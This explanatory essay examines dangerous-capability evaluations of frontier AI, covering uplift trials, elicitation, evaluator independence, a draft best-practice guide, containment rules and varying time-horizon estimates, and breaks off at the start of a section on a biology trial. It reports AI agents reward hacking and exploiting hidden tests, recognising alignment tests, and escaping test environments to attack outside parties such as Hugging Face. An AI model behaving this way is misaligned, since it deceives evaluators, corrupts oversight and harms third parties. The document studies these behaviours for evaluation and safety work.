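# Standards of good practice in dangerous-capability evaluation and their independence from AI developers

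## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what a shared standard would be

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators look mainly at biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. The companies that train the most capable models (the developers) run these tests before a release, and several also let outside organisations (third-party evaluators) run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards to apply.

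*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four main techniques. The cheapest is an automated question set, in which a second language model grades the model's answers against a rubric that domain experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps. For cyber skills this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a marker that the testers hid on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time probing how far the model will help them. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It planned to follow up a worrying score on those tests with red teaming and, for the most serious cases, several weeks of work that could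 include an uplift study.

All of these depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can really do. Evaluators may train the model further on the task, give it internet access, or remove the safeguards that make it refuse. If they do this badly, the model scores low, but that score is not evidence of safety. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

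### From a threat scenario to a release

Anthropic published an unusually full account of how it got from a test to a decision for Claude Opus 4, an older model released in May 2025. The process started with a threat scenario. Anthropic's policy tied levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to levels of capability. A model needed ASL-3 protections once it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

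Nobody can safely test that directly, so Anthropic tested a proxy. Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans against a rubric of the key steps. Anthropic set two thresholds for the result. A model that multiplied people's performance by 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one that multiplied it by 5 or more would add significant risk.

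The control group averaged 25%. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant had critical failures. So Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, and Anthropic could have stopped there, but it judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3.

The margins of error support that caution. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way on both the control and the Opus 4 averages. Moving each average to the edge of its margin gives a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. The trial also could not have reached the upper threshold of 5, because with a control average of 25%, perfect plans from every participant using the model would have produced a ratio of only 4.

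Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. The company's Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, a second internal team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided to release Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution and Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 set. Anthropic's safeguards plan for Opus 4 included classifiers that screen use in real time, later monitoring, access controls and a bounty for anyone who found a way round them.

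Anthropic's officers chose the stricter reading even though the score was on the safe side of the company's own threshold. They also had the discretion to choose the looser reading, and no outside evaluator had a vote.

Adding participants would not fix a further problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Anthropic itself called written plans a substantially weaker proxy for the real thing, since a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on skill learned only in a laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised the problem about developers' biological tests within a month of the release. It also applies outside biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to learn much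 from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

Newer models have reached higher thresholds in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only the goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 newer flaws. Its experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it built working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, delayed parts of its development and release, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers.

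Neither condition contains a number, and "many" and "hardened" leave a good deal to judgement. Anthropic's more recent decisions about biological risk also rely on judgement rather than a number. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because the model's weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce experts. When a later model, Mythos 5.2, again fell short of the higher threshold, the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but complained that nobody outside could tell what score would have changed it. That seems a fair complaint, because outsiders can at least find the mistake when a numerical threshold is a bad one, as it was in the Opus 4 trial.

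### Who runs the tests

Developers' own staff have the most access to the models being evaluated. Anthropic's team, for example, tested many versions of Opus 4 over the course of its training, including versions without safeguards, and few outsiders have had similar access.

A few specialist research organisations do much of the best-known third-party evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether models can carry out long tasks without supervision. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests biological capabilities. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, another nonprofit, has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Commercial firms also take part. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 trial, and the consultancy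 Accenture has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, meaning outsiders who work within a developer for a period with access to its internal systems and people.

Government institutes have secret knowledge of the threats that private bodies lack. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risk and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Such knowledge does not by itself give an institute the power to compel a developer to do anything. Academics can test any publicly available model, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

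Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR is the oldest of the well-known outside evaluators. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left her job as a researcher at OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told Time that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and that she would find it easier to press for safety from outside the company. Her project began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

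It first tested whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies of itself. The researchers gave models every advantage they could, including helpful tools and extra training, and the models of the day still did badly. Barnes's team took some comfort from this but did not expect it to last. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that "the evals are not ready."

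Because ARC Evals (now METR) had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, some people thought it was an auditor. METR corrected this, writing that the work had been "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, and had provided no meaningful oversight. The team had signed non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a decision to deploy. The team also had too little access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

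This is an unusually candid statement from an organisation that stood to gain from the confusion. METR's complaints concern the arrangement with the companies, so better test questions would not have fixed any of them.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A few weeks later, METR released a separate review of the pace of Anthropic's AI development, in which Anthropic had redacted some passages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, according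 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Method and operating conditions

People often use the word "standards" for two different kinds of rule, method standards and operating conditions. A method standard is a written rule on how to design, run and analyse a test. It might specify how many participants an uplift study needs, or what to conclude when the margin of error includes the threshold. Operating conditions are the terms under which an evaluator works: payment, conflicts of interest, access, time and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the evaluator and developer settle such terms in an agreement that covers access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection.

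A test can satisfy either sort of rule and fail the other. Suppose Anthropic had run the Opus 4 trial with two hundred participants, graders who did not know which plans came from which group, and an analysis plan filed before the first session. A reader could then trust the number, but would still not know whether Anthropic would have published a worse one or which trials it had decided not to run. Now suppose a university group, with its own money and no ties to any developer, gives three students the public version of the model for an afternoon. The model refuses their questions, their plans are no better than before, and the group reports no uplift. The group is independent, but its result is useless because it tested the model's safeguards and mistook that for a test of the model's capabilities.

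Before the public release of Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model, but SecureBio got four. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed this itself and noted that AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. SecureBio's competence and willingness to be frank were not in doubt, but it cut down what it tested because it had so little time.

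The SecureBio case also shows that the two sorts of rule are not fully separable. According to AISI, a good evaluation requires, among other things, a version of the model without safeguards, the means to fine-tune it, enough time, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Most of this can come only from the developer, so an evaluator that refuses the developer's money may still need its cooperation to do the test properly.

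The same organisation can also work under different conditions from one job to the next. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs private evaluations for developers and also publishes its own comparisons of models. In the announcement of its public tracker, Gray Swan (2026) stated that, unlike in its private evaluations, it pays for the public work itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings. This is the company's own account, but it correctly ties independence to the particular engagement rather than to the organisation.

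### Four checks

Most accounts describe the field's standards as immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls them "nascent" but fast-moving, and finds that outside assessments vary substantially in scope, access and rigour. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also calls the bodies that would set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes "nascent", and says that practice in the field relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

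However, "nascent" can describe both a written rule that nobody follows and one that evaluators follow until they first lose a client over it. Four questions help to distinguish such cases, and financial auditors and testing laboratories have an answer to each.

1. Is the standard written down, and have practitioners agreed to it? Auditors work to published rules such as the International Standards on Auditing. Testing laboratories have ISO/IEC 17025, which sets out what a competent laboratory must do.
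2. Do they follow it? In the United States a public board, the PCAOB, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Accreditation bodies send assessors into laboratories.
3. Can peers detect a breach? Auditors must keep working papers full enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what they did and why. Laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many of them and compares the answers.
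4. Does the standard hold when the party under examination (here, the developer) objects? An auditor can issue an adverse opinion, and a US-listed company that dismisses its auditor must publicly report significant recent disagreements between them. A laboratory that altered a result to please a customer would breach the impartiality rules on which its accreditation rests.

These professions set a high standard, and both took a long time to reach it. The US Congress created the PCAOB only in 2002, after the collapse of Enron had discredited the company's auditor. Laboratories also have an advantage that AI evaluators may never fully share. A chemist can check whether a laboratory measures lead correctly by sending it a water sample with a known amount of lead, but no one can check an AI evaluation the same way, because no one has a model whose ability to help build a weapon is already known.

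## The written standards for running a test

Since July 2026, evaluators have had an international written procedure for tests that a computer can grade. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, guides third-party evaluators in running an existing set of tasks on a language model. It is the Network's first such guide, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have since renamed it and shifted its work towards the science of measurement.

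Much of the guide relies on a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the Network refers readers to that draft for more detail at nearly every step. NIST published the draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), in January 2026. NIST called the practices preliminary in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The document was still a draft when the Network cited it in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

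In February, NIST (2026) wrote that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including the draft, and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the discussions. The ten members' agreement on the guide therefore shows that the others could accept an approach CAISI had largely worked out already. It is weaker evidence that ten groups of experts each reached that approach independently.

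The draft may also change. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by researchers at Princeton, urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough.

### From a worry to a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into company networks, and has 100 tasks that a computer can grade. Under the Network's procedure, the evaluator first writes down the test's purpose, because comparing two models requires different choices than estimating cyber risk does.

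The evaluator then defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability under test. "Hacking skill" is too vague, but "finding the security flaw in a short program" would work if the evaluator also states what it excludes, such as turning the flaw into a working attack or moving through a network unnoticed. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. The evaluator also has to explain why the tasks measure the ability and why the ability matters outside the test. Human scores on the same tasks help interpret the results, since a score of 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how well people do.

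The Network does not require a theory of how the ability would lead to harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the members' discussions before the July guide, lists the use of these "risk models" as one of the questions they had not settled. The guide mentions threat models only as one way to connect a test to its objective when the test does not measure the ability directly. Leaving out a theory of harm may be reasonable for a test of general knowledge, but it gives a dangerous-capability evaluation a weak basis. Anthropic's biological trial, for example, would make little sense without the threat scenario it started from.

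For the next step, choosing a test, the Network advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks (ready-made sets of tasks with a scoring method) and to read some of the tasks themselves. A benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading models if they all score near the top, and one with too many similar tasks may reward a single trick. Contamination is also a risk, because the tasks may have been in the model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk, and NIST has begun its own evaluation programme using blind data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will start with models that handle images as well as text.

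The guide also warns that evaluators who need a computer to grade the answers tend to drift towards whatever a computer can grade easily. Finding a given flaw in a program is easy to grade, because the flaw is either there or not, while choosing a sensible way into a particular company is much harder to grade but closer to what the evaluator was worried about. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate as part of designing the test, and to check a sample of automated grades against human ones.

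### Protocol and elicitation

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the run: which tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. The Network says that scoring should be the same for every model, but prompting need not be. Identical prompts can make a comparison unfair, because the wording may suit one model and keep another from showing what it can do. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is should usually adapt the prompts to it.

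In this adaptation, called elicitation, the evaluator rewrites unclear instructions, tries different formats and adjusts how much the model reasons before it answers. The Network wants the evaluator to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings that were tried and dropped. The evaluator should also report whether the model's safeguards were on and which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers' servers.

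The Network asks evaluators to elicit the level of performance that suits the test's objective, which need not be the model's maximum. For an office assistant, that might be what typical use would produce, while for a biological or cyber threat it would normally be the best performance a capable attacker could get.

### What 22 tasks can show

The guide's most specific rule is to keep the tasks used for this tuning separate from those that produce the final score. The Network calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and it recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks is for looking at the model's behaviour by hand. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the total, is for trying out prompts and settings. An evaluation set of 20–30% is for the reported score, and the evaluator should not look at it until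 the tuning is over.

With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration and 74 for tuning, and keep 22 for the reported score.

The separation matters because an evaluator who ignored the rule could report a score inflated by luck. Suppose the evaluator tried 20 prompts on the same 22 tasks and reported the best result. If the model's true success rate were 50% with every prompt, and the results varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 70%.

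Keeping the 22 tasks apart removes that bias, but it leaves a wide margin of error. If the model solves 11 of the 22, its score is 50%. The usual approximation for the margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.25/22), or about 0.21, so the interval runs from 29% to 71%. A developer with a threshold of 40% or 60% could not tell whether the model was above or below it.

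Running each task more often may do little to reduce the margin of error. If the model always solves 11 of the 22 tasks and never solves the other 11, ten more runs of each will give 50% again, and the evaluator will know no more about how the model would do on tasks outside the set. To bring the margin down to 5 percentage points, the evaluator would need to score the model on about 385 different tasks.

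The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 1,000 tasks, an evaluator could still tune on 74, score the model on 922 and get a margin of about 3 points. With 100 there is a real trade-off. Tuning on 20 tasks and scoring 76 would cut the margin to 11 points, but it would also give the evaluator less chance to find the prompts that bring out what the model can do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation I would expect the missed capability to be the costlier mistake, so

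 the larger tuning set is probably worth its price.

Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer than 100 tasks to divide. OpenAI built its new vulnerability set for Astra from 20 flaws, and the Network's percentages would leave four to six of them for the reported score. This shortage is unlikely to go away, because experts take a long time to make tasks of that kind.

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has an average score of 10%. Under pass@10, which counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts works, its score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average is more useful to a business that needs dependable work, but an attacker can keep trying, so pass@10 better reflects what an attacker could achieve. The Network leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should match it to the test's objective and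 report it.

### Records and debugging

The remaining steps resemble good software practice. The evaluator numbers each version of the test code so that anyone can trace a result to its version, and starts with small runs to catch faults before paying for a full one. The Network wants evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider and every setting. If a second language model does the grading, evaluators should keep its logs too. For more on reading logs, the Network refers readers to a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*.

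Logs matter because a total score can hide several kinds of fault. A model may find the answer online, disable the check it was supposed to pass, or refuse a task it could have done. It may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and the Network concedes that a model can do this without mentioning it in its output. Evaluators should therefore read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. They can use other language models to scan the rest, provided they check the scanners against human judgements.

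The Network's advice on detecting degraded models does not work well. A provider may run a model in a degraded form, so the Network tells evaluators to check that their results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. But a set of four tasks can produce only five scores (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), so it would reveal only very large faults. The check also leads evaluators to look harder for errors when their result differs from the developer's than when the two agree, even though both could be wrong in the same way.

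Preregistration would be a stronger protection. It means fixing the research plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. The Network calls it best practice in the guide's glossary and defines it to include approving draft reports before work on the model begins, but none of the steps in the body of the guide includes it.

### The tests that the guide leaves out

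The NIST draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide covers the first two. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, apart from a line on including margins of error, or how to build a new test. Most importantly, it excludes agentic tests, red teaming of safeguards, expert assessment, propensity tests and uplift studies, which supply most of the evidence used in decisions about dangerous capabilities.

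OpenAI based its judgement on Astra partly on agentic tests, in which the model built working attacks that no list of questions could have revealed. The Network thinks that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise extra problems, such as how to design the software around the model. For these problems, it refers evaluators to METR's 2024 *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, the NIST draft and two academic papers.

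Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether a model makes people more dangerous. The wide margins of error in Anthropic's bioweapons trial show how much evaluators need a rule on sample size. The Network refers them to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organisation RAND. A government text may follow. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on the subject to public comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI.)

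A question set cannot easily take the place of such a study. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study, among other things, how much uplift novices could get. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and with 600 questions the margin of error is only about 4 points. But this score measures the models' accuracy, not how much better a novice would do with their answers. That improvement depends on what the novice understands, believes and manages to carry out.

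For the other three kinds of test, the Network's list of exclusions names no alternative guidance:

- Red teaming of safeguards shows whether a determined user can get past a model's protections. When a developer releases a dangerous model on the strength of its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, the decision is only as good as this test.
- Expert assessment is necessary where only a specialist can tell a workable answer from a plausible one, as is often true in virology.
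- Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to copy itself to another computer and never try to, so evidence about loss of control has to cover inclination as well as ability.

The Network may address some of these areas in later publications. AISI reports that its next guides will pay particular attention to agents.

### A developer's advice

Two months before the Network finished its guide, the developer OpenAI published advice on agents and safeguards in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The playbook centres on the "harness", the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model carry out a task. OpenAI argues that the harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. For instance, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important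 parts stayed available to the model.

OpenAI and the Network both want evaluators to decide what a test is for before choosing how to run it, and to report the settings that affected the score. Both also warn about contamination, refusals, shortcuts and models that detect they are being tested. Their agreement is some evidence that this is sound measurement practice, since the governments have no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI and OpenAI gains little from warning that scores can be too low.

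OpenAI's examples also show how much such checks can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. When METR discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which would have been reassuring if reported alone. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison runs.

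OpenAI is stricter than the Network on elicitation. It holds that a claim about capability requires testing with the strongest credible setup, and calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound. In one of AISI's cyber exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

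OpenAI also wants evaluators to consider the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and one in 50 works, a success costs $2,500 on average. A criminal group could afford that many times over, so even a 2% success rate may be dangerous.

A safeguard test with too large a budget could also overstate the danger, as OpenAI cautions. The choice of attacker therefore matters, because a developer that persuades an evaluator to assume one with a small budget will get a better result. No written rule sets how large that budget should be.

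OpenAI's position as a developer shows most clearly in the tools it recommends. It reasonably asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to work that way. But it also suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, and that harness may suit OpenAI's models best. This would favor OpenAI in an ordinary comparison, but in a dangerous-capability test it would make rivals' models look safer than they are. The Network also recommends its own members' tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, but neither country is selling the models under test.

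OpenAI's advice is weakest on statistics. Unlike the Network's, it does not tell evaluators to separate tuning tasks from scored ones, and it does not ask for margins of error or enough tasks to support a conclusion. An evaluator who followed only the playbook could build an excellent harness, try it on a dozen tasks and report the best result. Neither OpenAI nor the Network covers propensity tests, and OpenAI says it has not resolved how outsiders should do them.

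### Keeping the model inside the test

The steps that make elicitation work, such as giving the model internet access and removing its safeguards, also make a test more hazardous to others. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have rules for containing them as well as for measuring them. The Network's guide has very little on containment. It recommends sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model's code, mainly to stop cheating. Its glossary adds that they reduce security risks but leaves their configuration to other guidance. OpenAI's playbook gives no advice on containment.

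This omission proved serious in 2026. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Others involved an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. The Mitiga co-founder puts the true total above 80, but that is his own tally and his company works in security, so the lower figure is safer to use.

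Anthropic blamed some of the failures mainly on faults in the harness and in its own operations. A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Such a test also fails as a measurement, because if a model attacks a real company that it believes is simulated, the evaluator learns little about whether it would knowingly attack a real one.

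Discovery was often slow. Anthropic said a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

The US government responded on October 16 with ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they came from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, and to let it reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, and to plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it shouldn't. Before restarting an agent after an incident, operators should confirm that the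 monitors and the shutdown mechanism work.

A list of approved addresses would probably have limited the damage in Anthropic's case, even with the misunderstanding. A rule specifying whether the developer or its partner must confirm that the network is closed would have addressed the cause more directly.

The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if an outsider caused it by inserting hostile text into the agent's input. The agencies do include cases in which an agent exploits a weakness created by human error. The definition is still hard to apply to a model whose operators told it to break into a simulated company but accidentally gave it a real one as its target,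 because the model followed their instructions but attacked a company they never meant it to attack.

The Mitiga executive's main complaint is that the practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the victims was doing either when an agent reached it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response, possibly adding a part on harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. For now, the agencies advise an organisation to start or resume a test only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and they let those leaders decide what level is acceptable.

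## Whether competent evaluators reach the same result

An evaluator who follows all the written advice on objectives, elicitation and records can still face choices it leaves open, and these can change the result. For example, in June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

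### Three time horizons for one model

To estimate a time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it mostly pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

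p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂ t − a))

Fitting the curve gives the values of a and b. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, t = 2^(a/b).

Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol put an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

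| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | far outside the range that METR trusts |

The estimates differ so widely because a small change in the scores on long tasks can greatly change the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. If rescoring raises the second figure to 60%, the curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 19 hours. At 70%, it crosses at about 210 hours, even though the model was never tested on a task longer than eight hours.

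METR's suite has few long tasks to constrain the upper end of its estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

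Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures makes sense because a stolen answer is no evidence that the model can do the work. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate a dangerous model's ability. Discarding those runs avoids guessing whether it could have, but the score is unbiased only if cheating was unrelated to task difficulty. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve, the remaining tasks would overstate its ability.

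Counting cheating as success is hardest to defend in software engineering evaluations and easier to defend in cyber evaluations, where finding a hidden flaw in a computer system is the skill being tested. But if cheating counts, the hours assigned to a task no longer measure its difficulty, because they record how long a person took to solve it honestly, and nobody measured how long a person would need to find the exploit.

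The right treatment therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and evaluators have no agreed rule for choosing it. The Network's guide covers neither agentic tests nor the analysis of results. METR has its own rule and could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate. That figure would have looked unremarkable, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR instead published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

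The result also depends on detecting the cheating, because METR would score an undetected cheat as a success under every rule. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A second evaluator with the same tasks but slightly different instructions might get a different set of cheating runs, so its results under all three rules might differ from METR's.

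METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but neither kind of evidence is a good replacement for the failed measurement. The scores came from the company whose model was being evaluated, and evaluators cannot tell from a trend whether a particular model has departed from it.

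Estimates can be uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability.

Outsiders have also questioned the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for models barely increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5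 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes much further and doubts that the benchmark shows anything of substance. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes some of this, acknowledging that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that its human times are probably too long because the contractors lack the context an employee would have. These faults limit what can be inferred about jobs or the economy from a time horizon. They matter less for comparing two models on the same tasks, where Fithian's correction is more useful because it shows which comparisons are misleading.

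### A trial that supports two conclusions

METR's three estimates came from a disagreement about scoring. Readers can also disagree about what a result means even when nobody disputes the scores. The best example in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a real laboratory.

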